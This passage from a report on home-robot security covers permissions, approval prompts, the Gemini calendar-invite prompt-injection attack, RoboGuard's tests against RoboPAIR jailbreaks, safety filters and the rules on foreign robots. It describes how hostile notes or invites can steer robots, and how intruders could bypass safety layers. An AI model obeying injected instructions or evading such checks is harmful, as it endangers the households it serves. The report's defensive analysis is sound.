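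Permissions are harder to enforce on a robot with hands than on a software agent because the robot can operate objects that have no access controls. A smart lock can reject an unauthorized request, but to stop a robot from sliding open an ordinary bolt, the permission system has to recognize a series of arm movements as opening a door. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the model a small set of named skills with limits on each, which would let the system block "open a door". If the model sends movements directly to the motors, the system has no such label to check.

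### Asking a resident first

Asking the parent is the only one of the four designs that could let in the unexpected courier. The robot sends a picture and a question to her phone and waits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if nobody answers, so the door would stay shut while she was in a long meeting. If she does answer, security depends on her judgment, and she may well let the burglar in.

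People approve most of a machine's permission requests. Anthropic reports that users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

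Anthropic's automatic checker caught 89% of the same commands. The company was promoting the checker, and approving a line of code is different from approving a robot's request to open a door. Still, a drop that large is a strong reason not to have a robot ask permission to open every cupboard.

The wording of the approval prompt also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or rejected an agent's requests. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but 24.2% when the prompt included the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action. With the second prompt, they also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8% instead of 91.7%) and took twice as long. A plain list of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the difference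 between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

If the parent is expecting a parcel, a prompt that only asks "Open the back door?" would be a poor one. A better prompt would state that the idea came from an unsigned note, that the house is empty and that opening the door would let in whoever is outside. Earlier approvals also matter, because steps that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The parent might approve unbolting the door to take out the rubbish and, later, leaving a heavy bag on the threshold, without realizing that the bag will hold the door open.

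Rules set in advance would leave people fewer actions to review, but people seem reluctant to commit to them. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes acted outside its task. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these extra actions, while those who first wrote standing rules blocked only about 40%. The rule writers had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about.

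The opposite shortcut is to approve everything. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), an "always allow" option reduces fatigue but widens what the system trusts without the user noticing. In 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined, the user had let the agent act without asking. For outside doors, a fixed rule against opening them while the house is empty is probably safest, though some parcels will be missed.

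### What Google changed in Gemini

Google adopted a mix of these methods after Nassi and colleagues used calendar invitations to control devices in a home. The researchers reported the attack to Google in February 2025 and worked with the company on fixes, according to Android Authority. Particle.news' *Google Reinforces Gemini Defenses After Calendar Invite Promptware Attack* reports that Google now filters the assistant's output, restricts the web addresses it can use, asks the user to confirm sensitive actions and uses AI classifiers to detect suspicious text.

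The confirmation is the most relevant of these to a robot because it can stop an action even when the classifier has missed the attack. It needs to name the action, because in some of the original attacks the hidden instruction was set to trigger only after the user made an ordinary reply. An answer to some other question must not count as consent.

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed that, despite the repairs, a calendar invitation could still make Gemini reveal details of private meetings. Google then fixed that flaw too. The attack exposed data and did not move anything in a home, but it got past the new defences through the same channel as before.

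### Whose approval counts

A robot that accepts spoken approval has to verify who is speaking. Software can now imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio, which a thief could get from a home robot's recordings, such as those Energize Lab left exposed. Ma and colleagues do not accept a name written in an email as proof of who sent it, and a robot should not accept a familiar voice as proof of who is speaking. It could let anyone tell it to stop or fetch a book, but require a fingerprint or a code on the parent's phone to open a door.

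None of this settles what to do when two residents disagree. Yan's software applies the strictest rule when several rules match. In a family, either adult could then keep the robot out of a bedroom, which seems right. But a controlling partner could also forbid the robot to open the front door for someone who wants to leave. If one person's approval is enough instead, the robot could do anything the most careless adult allows.

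Different actions probably need different rules. Any resident should be able to stop the robot or keep it out of their own room, and no one should be able to use it to stop another adult from leaving the house. A risky chore could require two approvals, although a single parent would then need a relative to give the second. These rules depend on the maker giving each adult separate permissions, and they don't help if an abusive account holder can change them all.

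### Keeping data in the house

A robot that processes pictures on its own computer doesn't have to send every picture to the maker. Fewer employees and contractors can see pictures of the family's bathroom, and a break-in at the maker exposes fewer pictures. Running the model on the robot also improves security because the model doesn't depend on a cloud service. Gong and colleagues point out that a compromised cloud service can manipulate the information that reaches the model.

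On-device processing doesn't stop the robot from mistaking the note on the doormat for an authorized instruction, because the robot can make that mistake without an internet connection. It may even make the mistake more likely, since the model has to be small enough to run on the robot. It also doesn't protect the robot's pictures from an intruder with root access or from a remote operator during a session.

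Deleting data quickly limits how far back a thief can look. If the robot keeps video for a week, someone who gains access to the robot for an hour gets that hour plus the previous week of family life, instead of years. The deletion policy has to cover backups and contractors' copies too. Deletion can also remove a planted instruction. Liu and colleagues warn that long-term memory can turn a brief attack into a lasting one. This might happen if the robot saved "the courier uses the back door" as a household habit.

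However, a robot that deletes everything after a week will also lose its record of the child's peanut allergy, and an investigator may find no trace of a break-in. The maker could delete the video but keep a log of door openings and a short list of facts the parent has confirmed.

### When the attacker reaches the permissions

The strongest argument for permissions is that they work even when the model is wrong. A robot without permission to open the door can't open it, even if the burglar's note completely misleads the model.

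Permissions can keep hostile instructions from becoming actions only if the attacker can't alter the permission system. Narisetty and colleagues apply a standard from 1972 to such systems, which requires the permission check to cover every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. A home robot could fail all three requirements. A forgotten maintenance command might skip the check, an intruder with root access might control the computer that runs it, and its rules might depend on a language model too complex to verify.

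The labels are another weak point. If the system marks the burglar's note as a message from the parent, every later check will reach the wrong answer even if it works correctly. Liu and colleagues similarly warn about checks that rely on a false description of the room. They also found that only 2 of 61 published defences cover the network and cloud services that carry messages between a robot's parts.

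If the app lets the account holder change permissions, a thief with the parent's password can bypass these protections by giving himself permission to open the back door. The maker's ownership check will accept him as the parent. The maker could require a code typed on the robot itself before any new permission takes effect, which would stop a thief in another city unless he also had root access.

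## Can a separate safety layer prevent physical harm?

A *safety layer* is a part of the robot, separate from the AI model, that can block or change a movement before it happens. It can apply the same limits whether a command comes from a thief, a hostile note or the model's own mistake. So if a thief uses the parent's password to give himself permission to use the robot's hands, he may still be unable to make them hit anyone. The robot's body can also protect people without any software.

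### A light, soft body

A moving robot's energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. At 1.4 metres a second, NEO's walking pace, a 30 kg robot has about 29 joules and a 60 kg robot about 59. Speed matters more than mass, because doubling the speed quadruples the energy. 1X lists NEO's top running speed as 6.2 metres a second, at which a 30 kg robot has about 577 joules. A home robot has little reason to run indoors, so a maker could cap its speed in the motor electronics, where neither the app nor the AI model can raise the limit.

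Padding spreads a blow over a larger area and a longer time. 1X wraps NEO in a soft polymer lattice and encloses its joints so that they can't trap fingers. NEO's limbs are also light and yield when a person pushes against them. Figure puts foam around the pinch points on Figure 03 and covers the robot in fabric.

1X also reports a *head injury criterion* below 250 for NEO. This score combines how sharply a blow accelerates the head with how long the acceleration lasts. US crash-test rules for cars set much higher limits, 700 for a dummy the size of an average man and 570 for one the size of a three-year-old. But 1X doesn't give the speed of the impact or say which part of NEO struck the head, and the score is hard to interpret without the speed. If the padding behaves like a simple spring, doubling the speed multiplies the score by about 5.7.

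The arms may be more dangerous than the body. NEO's hands can move at 8 metres a second. If a hand and forearm weighed 1 kg, they would have 32 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, slightly more than the whole robot has when walking. A 1 kg pan in the hand would double that. Padding also helps little when the robot holds a knife or a full kettle, because the knife or water reaches the child first.

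Limits on force have a similar problem, because some chores require enough force to hurt someone. To carry 25 kg, a robot has to push upwards with about 245 newtons, and the same force could injure a child it had pinned against a wall. A maker could set a low limit for most chores and raise it only for heavy loads, but some part of the robot would then have to distinguish a box from a child. Limits on grip have the same problem, since a hand that can open a tight jar can also crush a finger. Figure's fingertip sensors detect as little as three grams of pressure, but software still controls how hard the hand squeezes.

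### Slowing down near people

A *safety filter* sits between the AI model and the motors and changes a proposed movement only if it would break a limit. One common type uses a *control barrier function*, *h*(*x*), which gives the safety margin for each state *x* of the robot and its surroundings. The margin is positive in a safe state, zero at the boundary and negative in an unsafe state. The filter allows a movement only if

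d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, and *α* is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up the margin. A robot far from the boundary may approach it fast, but it must slow down as it gets closer and may not cross it.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from the parent, who is standing still. At a distance *d*, the margin is *h* = *d* − 0.3. If the robot walks towards her at speed *v*, the margin shrinks at that speed, so the rule becomes *v* ≤ *α*(*d* − 0.3). It allows these approach speeds, in metres a second:

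| Distance from the parent | α = 1 per second | α = 0.25 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 m | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0 |

With *α* at 1, a robot walking at 1.4 metres a second would start to slow down 1.7 metres from the parent. It would take about 1.25 seconds to get from 1.0 to 0.5 metres away, and would keep slowing without ever reaching 0.3 metres. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) used this lower value in tests with a robot dog. It leaves more room for error, but a humanoid using it in a small kitchen would barely move.

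Usually many movements satisfy the rule, and the filter picks the one closest to what the model proposed. It therefore slows a step towards the parent but hardly affects a step past her. If the margin is positive at the start and every movement satisfies the rule, the margin cannot become negative. Engineers can prove this, but the proof assumes that the robot measures the distance correctly and that its legs move as the filter commands.

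A fixed minimum distance also rules out contact that people want. A robot can't hand over a cup or help an old man out of a chair from 0.3 metres away, so for those tasks the filter has to limit the robot's force instead of its distance.

### Filters that take meaning into account

A safety filter that considers only distance treats a cup of water and a dry sponge alike. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that distinguishes between them. The robot makes a three-dimensional map with labelled objects, a language model identifies which situations would be dangerous, and a control barrier function enforces the resulting limits. Tsai and colleagues report that, in physical tests, the filter restricted an arm differently depending on whether it held the water or the sponge. In a kitchen, the filter kept the arm from putting a spray can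 on the stove or heating a metal cup in the microwave.

CORE, the system that Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues tested, does something similar for walking. A model that handles images and text uses the camera image to generate rules about where the robot may go, based on four relations (on, near, around and between). It might forbid the area *around* a wet-floor sign, or the gap *between* traffic cones even if the robot would easily fit. Other software then finds the sign or cones in the image and marks the forbidden area on a map divided into 20-centimetre squares. A control barrier function keeps the robot out of that area.

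The researchers first tried CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. They then ran 30 trials on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. In half of the tests, the robot's ordinary controller headed for a place it shouldn't enter. In the other half its route was safe, and the filter had to let it through. These are the numbers of correct outcomes:

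| Filter | Simulation, unsafe route stopped | Simulation, safe route completed | Spot, unsafe route stopped | Spot, safe route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Rules written in advance by a language model | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

One of CORE's four failures on Spot came from an over-cautious rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, CORE put a hazard in the wrong place or failed to identify an object correctly. The mathematical part worked every time, and the errors came from the AI models that set the boundaries. This kind of filter is separate from the model that moves the robot, but it still relies on AI judgment.

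CORE is also slow. Its main model needed an average of 4.1 seconds for each picture, while the controller updated every 0.1 seconds. A robot walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover 5.7 metres in 4.1 seconds, which is longer than many kitchens. In two of the simulated failures, the model detected the hazard too late to stop the robot. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds but was right about unsafe areas only 67% of the time, compared with 85% for the larger one.

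Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated that the robot would stay out of unsafe areas on at least 90% of its journeys, if their estimate of the model's detection rate was correct. Most robot software comes with no such guarantee. But a household robot that made 20 journeys a day could enter an unsafe area twice a day and still meet it. Many of these lapses would be harmless, such as a few steps on a wet floor, but the guarantee doesn't distinguish them from serious ones.

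### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A movement filter checks one small step at a time, whereas a *plan checker* checks the whole list of steps before the robot starts. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a plan checker called RoboGuard against RoboPAIR, the jailbreaking program that several of them had helped build.

The robot's designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, harm no one and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model uses the robot's current map of places, objects and people to turn these into specific rules, written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. For instance, the rule against harming people might become "never go to region 3" while someone is standing there. This model doesn't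 receive the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't influence it. A conventional program then checks each step of the robot's plan against the specific rules and, if the plan breaks one, substitutes a plan that doesn't.

The RoboGuard tests used seven harmful tasks from the RoboPAIR study, each worded in ten ways and tried in three simulated settings, for a total of 210 tests per attack. With RoboPAIR's requests, the robot accepted an unsafe plan in 92.3% of tests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. With RoboGuard, the rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal rules and the robot's map and adapt to them. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 jailbreaks, all of which had worked without it, and allowed all ten harmless tasks.

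Like CORE's failures, RoboGuard's came from missing or wrong rules rather than weak enforcement. In some tests, for example, the second model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning in writing before producing the rules, the attack success rate in one setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one physical test, the robot received an order to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot look around, then added a rule against approaching the person once the robot found them. That worked, but RoboGuard would have no rule about a four-year-old behind the sofa if the robot didn't notice her. If the robot copies text from signs and labels into the map, an attacker might also get hostile text to the second model that way.

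Plan checkers also need a plan in a form they can process, and a vision-language-action model may never produce one. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes another method, which calculates the states a plan could put the robot in and rejects the plan if any are unsafe. It also describes SAFER, in which one language model adds safety checks to the plan and another scores the result. Using several models may catch more mistakes, though models trained on similar data could easily miss the same ones.

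### Switching to a simpler controller

If no small change would make a movement safe, the robot can switch to a *fallback controller*, a simpler program that engineers have been able to check thoroughly. The AI model runs the robot most of the time, and a monitor hands control to the fallback when necessary. The handover has to happen early enough for the fallback to prevent harm.

Suppose the robot needs 51 centimetres to stop sharply from walking pace, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The robot can travel 14 centimetres between checks, so the monitor has to act 65 centimetres before the robot reaches its 30-centimetre limit, or 95 centimetres from the parent. If the robot is carrying a bowl of soup, it might need 61 centimetres to stop without spilling, and the monitor would have to act 105 centimetres from the parent.

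The monitor therefore needs information about what the robot is carrying, such as soup. Tsai and colleagues note that there may be no single safe fallback, because letting go can drop an object on someone and freezing can make the robot lose its balance. A maker could provide several fallbacks, such as stopping, setting down the load and stepping back, but choosing between them requires some of the same information about the room that the AI model may have got wrong.

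### When the off switch makes things worse

The oldest fallback is the red emergency button. On a factory arm bolted to the floor, the button can cut the power, and brakes hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot uses its motors to stay upright, so it falls if the button cuts its power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that this fall may be more dangerous than whatever made someone press the button.

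A 30 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres releases about 206 joules, seven times its kinetic energy when walking. A 60 kg robot would release twice that. Anything the robot is holding, such as a pan of boiling water, falls too, and an old man leaning on the robot would lose his support. Humanoids also fall without anyone causing it, and Fortune (2025) reported that NEO "sometimes" falls over.

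A *controlled stop* is usually better for a humanoid. The robot puts down its load and sits or kneels before cutting its own power. This takes time and needs working motors and software, which may be what has failed. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of RBQ, a legged robot, to allow up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground and more on slopes. RBQ's emergency button is on its rear, so a person in front of a malfunctioning robot has to reach around it.

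The industry has been slow to settle how a humanoid should stop in an emergency. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a conference session that humanoids lacked even "that easy big red button", Tech Briefs reported. A household would probably need both a spoken "stop" that anyone can use and that leaves the robot standing, and a button that cuts the power at once. Cutting the power could make the robot fall, but that is still better than leaving it running when it is on fire or won't let go of someone's arm.

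### What the ISO standards cover

The main safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014 for personal care robots. According to Tsai and colleagues, it addresses hazards to people and, where relevant, to pets and property, in any use that a maker intends or could reasonably foresee.

A new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace the current edition and also cover commercial service robots. It sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people and gives guidance on *functional safety*, which is whether protective systems work when needed. ISO registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025. The draft was still in the approval phase in June 2026, and ISO does not appear to have published the new edition since.

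Another draft, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), deals directly with robots that could become unstable without power, but it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes household robots and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for them. It also excludes any robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a fully teleoperated humanoid would fall outside it even in a factory. In June 2026 a committee was still reviewing this draft, and there is no sign of a later version. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which would set common rules for industrial and service robots, is at an even earlier stage.

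A company that builds a humanoid for homes can use a general standard for service robots, but ISO hasn't finished a standard specifically for machines that must balance. According to Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, the IEEE Humanoid Study Group spent 18 months on the problem and called for new tests of stability and of how robots fall. The group's report, *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), lays out future work but doesn't set a standard.

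*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers had been slow to apply the key safety standards. Most of the studies focused on physical safety, and fewer covered cybersecurity. This gap matters because a robot that passes every collision test can still be dangerous if an intruder can switch off its protections.

### Can an intruder get around the safety layer?

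Tsai and colleagues assume that nothing else in the robot can bypass the safety mechanism. But an intruder with full control of the main computer, which UniBLEed gave on Unitree's G1, could delete a safety filter running on it or send commands straight to the motors. Liu and colleagues treat motor commands and the logic that halts a robot as a separate attack surface.

A stronger design would put the filter on a small separate computer that every motor command has to pass through. This computer would need its own distance sensors. Otherwise, an intruder with control of the main computer could hide the child from it. Tsai and colleagues cite a similar design, FEARL, in which a small safety module gets dedicated sensor data and only limited information from the large AI model.

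The main computer could also be allowed to tighten the limits but not loosen them. For example, the AI model could request a lower speed when it detects that a cup is hot, but the ordinary speed limit would still apply if a hostile note made it mistake a knife for a spoon. The same limits should apply to remote operators, because otherwise a thief with an operator's account could ignore them.

Separate hardware adds cost, and its filter is hard to update both securely and quickly. If the maker can change the filter over the internet, someone who breaks into the maker's servers might be able to change it too. If only a technician with a cable can change it, a mistake could remain in thousands of homes for months. A reasonable compromise might be a signed update that takes effect only after someone in the house presses a button on the robot.

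The trials of CORE and RoboGuard don't show how well any of this would work. The strongest attacker tested against RoboGuard could see the system's internal rules but could not change them or take over the computer it ran on.

### Enough time and information to act

Tsai and colleagues also assume that the robot still has enough time, information and control to do something safe. If the child runs at 2 metres a second towards a robot one metre away, and *α* is 1, the filter allows the margin to shrink by only 0.7 metres a second, so the robot would have to back away at 1.3 metres a second. If there is a wall behind it, no movement satisfies the rule. CORE's calculations assume that standing still is always an option, which is reasonable for stationary hazards such as wet floors and traffic cones but not for a moving child.

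A fast-moving hand leaves a safety filter even less time to act. At 8 metres a second, NEO's hand would travel 80 centimetres during one of CORE's 0.1-second steps. A filter that checked a thousand times a second would cut the travel between checks to 8 millimetres. A simple distance check can run that fast, but a large model that interprets images can't. Liu and colleagues list the conflict between strong semantic checks and real-time response among the field's open problems.

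Better sensors would give a robot more information about hazards. Tsai and colleagues suggest thermal sensing, for example, so that a robot could tell a hot glass from a cold one before handing it over. If the robot can't establish a relevant fact, they want it to take only actions that would be safe under every remaining possibility. This is sound advice, but a robot that followed it strictly might refuse to carry any drink past a doorway in case a child was behind it.

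Tsai and colleagues write that once a robot can no longer prevent harm, it should aim to limit the damage and recover. At that point a light, padded body is more useful than a sophisticated safety filter, because it can reduce injury even when the robot has not detected a child.

### Harm without a dangerous movement

A robot can do a great deal of harm while moving slowly and gently and keeping its distance from people. It can film the family, open the front door to a stranger, take someone's passport or shout abuse. It can also fail to help an old man lying injured on the floor, because standing still breaks none of the limits in its filter.

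Sinha and colleagues warn that someone could steer a robot to record people in private settings or to target children. Tsai and colleagues leave privacy violations out of their proposal unless they lead to physical harm. A plan checker can cover some of these cases. RoboGuard had a privacy rule, and secret surveillance was one of the seven tasks the researchers tested. But if the plan is to open the front door, RoboGuard's map won't show whether the woman on the porch is the parent's sister or a thief. Whether to open the door depends on whom the parent has allowed in, so the permission system has to handle that decision.

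Some of these harms have physical remedies that don't depend on the robot's software. A lens cover prevents filming no matter who controls the robot, but the robot can't work while the cover is on. An automatic shut-off on the stove limits the damage from a forgotten burner, whether the robot or the parent left it on.

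## Who should be made to secure home robots, and by what rules?

Households can take a few precautions themselves, but only the maker can secure its servers or build a safety layer into the robot. Buyers can rarely tell whether the maker has done either.

There are three main proposals for securing home robots. The first is to make every company meet the same security duties, wherever it is based. The second is to keep out robots from rival states, because a security standard can't protect a household from a maker that is following its own government's orders. The third is to give buyers labels to compare and let courts make careless companies pay damages, because its supporters expect detailed rules to become outdated and to cost small makers the most. The European Union and the UK have mostly chosen the first approach. In 2026 the United States restricted foreign-made robots.

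### Duties for every maker

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied since 29 April 2024 to most consumer products that connect to the internet, including home robots. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader but takes effect in stages. The EU has moved several technology deadlines in recent years, so the dates given here are those in the adopted laws.

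| | UK law | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 29 April 2024 | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| Default passwords | Unique to each product, or chosen by the user | Secure settings by default and protection against unauthorized access |
| Updates | No duty to issue any | Free security updates, installed automatically by default where that suits the product |
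| Support period | Any length, but the maker must publish it | At least five years, unless people will use the product for less time |
| Flaw reports from outsiders | A public contact, and a stated time for replies | A public contact and a policy for handling reports |
| Reports to authorities | None | A first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw |
| Largest fine | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

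The UK law covers only a few common faults. A maker could promise just three months of security updates and still comply, as long as it published the end date. The password rule would probably have banned the single login shared by all the robot lawnmowers, but it would not have banned the fixed encryption keys in Unitree's robots, because the law doesn't count cryptographic keys as passwords.

The EU act regulates more of how a product works. It covers a maker's cloud service if the product needs that service for one of its functions, so a server's failure to check who owns a robot counts as a fault in the robot. The maker must assess the risks before sale, collect only the data the product needs and limit its attack surface. Most home robots don't seem to fit the act's list of "important" products, which includes smart locks and baby monitors, so their makers could generally assess their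 own compliance.

The 24-hour duty applies only when someone malicious has used a flaw, so a researcher finding one in good faith does not trigger it. It would not have applied to the Shark vacuum flaw, which no criminal is known to have used. The act's separate duty to fix flaws without delay would cover a repair as slow as SharkNinja's, but it does not apply until December 2027.

A humanoid that goes on sale in early 2027 will remain exempt from most of the act unless its maker later modifies it substantially, but the reporting duty covers older products too. In the meantime, EU radio equipment rules have required internet-connected products to protect networks and personal data since August 2025.

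### A machine with no defined task

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, deals with physical danger. It requires control systems to withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to create a hazardous situation. Makers must also protect safety software from tampering and keep a record of its versions for five years. These duties would apply to an attack in which an intruder switches off a humanoid's safety filter.

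The regulation may not apply to every home robot, because it excludes household appliances that already fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi is probably such an appliance. A humanoid that folds laundry and also helps an old man out of a chair is harder to classify, so its maker may have considerable room to argue over whether the regulation applies.

The regulation is also hard to apply to general-purpose AI. If a machine's control system changes its own behaviour as it learns, the regulation requires the machine to stay within its "defined task and movement space". That makes sense for a robot that stacks boxes in a marked area, but the maker of a humanoid that accepts any spoken request would have to define its task as something like "housework", which rules out very little. It is unclear whether a model that learns only at the factory and reaches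 the robot in an update counts as changing its own behaviour.

### What the United States restricted

Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which bars new models from getting that approval. In its public notice, the FCC attributes the judgment behind the listing to a group of government agencies convened by the White House and says that the law required it to act on the group's findings (FCC, 2026).

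The agencies' stated reasons were that reliance on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security, and that weak security could endanger infrastructure and people. Their concern about weak security included foreign spies, who might watch Americans through the robots or "remotely commandeer" the machines.

K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists the three incidents the agencies cited: the flaw that gave a stranger access to thousands of robot vacuums, the 2025 takeover of Unitree robots, and an April 2025 report of a hidden remote-access service in foreign-made robot dogs, possibly installed before sale. The report about robot dogs is the most relevant to fears of deliberate access, although a forgotten maintenance tool can look much like one installed for spying.

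The definition covers far more than humanoids. According to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), it takes in mobile ground robots that:

- work at a distance from a human operator, on commands or sensor data
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), counting the docking station
- have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls navigation, movement, data collection or remote command

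The definition covers robot vacuums and lawnmowers but not fixed arms. It also excludes a 1 kg talking companion, even one that records children's conversations.

### Robots already in homes

Families can keep the robots they have. According to a fact sheet (FCC, 2026), shops can also keep importing and selling any model the agency had already approved. Some of the models whose weaknesses helped justify the restriction therefore remain on sale.

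The FCC's rules would have blocked software changes to robots on the list, including approved ones, so security updates needed an exception. Until at least 1 January 2029, FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows updates that protect consumers. A family that buys an approved robot in December 2026 can count on about two years of permitted updates, compared with six months if it buys the same model in July 2028. The FCC may extend the date, as it did for drones and routers.

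K&L Gates notes that hardware changes still need a separate waiver. A maker that wanted to add an independent safety computer to an approved foreign-made humanoid might have to keep selling the old design while it sought permission for the improved one.

A company can ask the Department of War to exempt a new model from the FCC's robotics ban. *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company* (Davis, 2026) reported in September that the Swedish robot-mower maker Husqvarna was the first robot maker to succeed. By the end of October, 13 robot makers had exemptions, but the only vacuum maker among them was the US start-up Matic, according to *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026). Applicants must submit a plan for moving production to the United States. The law firm K&L Gates thinks the process looks more like a manufacturing commitment than a purely technical security audit.

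A US-made robot avoids the restriction if American parts account for more than 65% of its component costs. A humanoid assembled in California could therefore count as foreign if most of the money spent on its parts went abroad. From 2029 the threshold is 75% according to Crowell & Moring and 70% according to K&L Gates. The 75% figure matches the federal purchasing rule that Crowell & Moring cites.

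### The argument from a maker's government

Damion Shelton, chairman of the US humanoid maker Agility Robotics, cited the G1 research's findings on remote takeover and data collection to a Senate subcommittee on science and manufacturing. He argued that Chinese humanoids were becoming good value for early buyers, which he called "a siren's call". Alias Robotics, whose founder did some of the research, reported his testimony in *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate*. Neither Alias nor Shelton, whose company competes with the G1's maker, Unitree, is disinterested, but the flaws they describe were real.

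A government's power to give a robot's maker orders is a better reason to care where the robot comes from than those flaws, since any maker can leave a Bluetooth link unprotected and later repair it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work. A 2021 rule also requires makers to report security flaws to the Chinese government within two days of learning of them, which may be long before owners have a fix.

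A government order requiring a robot's maker to send out a harmful update could defeat most technical protections. The maker would sign the update with its genuine key, so every robot would accept it. An ownership check wouldn't help, because the maker runs the server that does the checking. Researchers who took the robot apart before the update would find nothing wrong.

Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* argues that the United States restricted foreign robots in time, before they became as deeply embedded in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment had in communications networks. It also welcomes the protected market the restriction gives American makers.

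Other governments can compel companies too. Laws in the United States and the UK let officials demand data or technical help, usually with some form of judicial approval. A family in Berlin might reasonably worry about an American robot for the same reason, though perhaps less. There appears to be no public case of a government using a home robot's updates against a household, so the concern is based on what the law allows and what the technology makes possible.

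### Testing the country of origin

In this small sample, a maker's nationality is a poor predictor of careless security. SharkNinja and Ghost Robotics, whose robots had some of the most serious published flaws, are both American. Ghost's Vision 60 robot dog had an open administration page, and Modern Robotics reports that an altered app could also join a live session alongside the real operator without being noticed. Unitree, a Chinese company, repaired its cloud faster in 2026 than SharkNinja did.

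These cases make ordinary flaws weaker evidence for restricting robots by country of origin. They don't refute the argument about government orders, which would hold even if Chinese robots had fewer accidental flaws than American ones.

The FCC's rule also doesn't fit well with the argument about government orders. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that the rule depends on where and how a company produces a robot, not on who owns the company. Husqvarna needed an exemption even though its home country, Sweden, is a NATO ally of the United States. If iRobot built a vacuum in Ohio from mostly American parts, the vacuum would apparently escape the restriction, even though iRobot now belongs to its Chinese supplier, Shenzhen Picea Robotics, which is subject to Chinese law.

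A rule aimed more closely at the risk of government orders would be based on who can sign software updates, who can open the stored video, and which country's courts can give those people orders. It would be harder to enforce because a company can change owners or move its signing keys without changing anything a customs officer could see.

The restriction may also hurt the industry its supporters hope to build. IDC estimates that US revenue from humanoids in 2030 would be 58% lower than without the restriction (Ganglani, 2026, *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*). Humanoid makers replace their models quickly, so they need new approvals more often than vacuum makers do. American companies also buy many of their humanoids' motors and batteries from China. IDC (2026) notes that the rule would most hurt humanoids, the category it was designed to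 protect.

IDC (2026) expects US revenue from cleaning, commercial and humanoid robots combined to be 4% below its earlier forecast in 2027 and 18% below it by 2030. Ganglani gives the 18% for cleaning robots alone, but IDC clearly applies it to all three types. IDC's model assumes the restriction lasts, and new exemptions would make the shortfall smaller.

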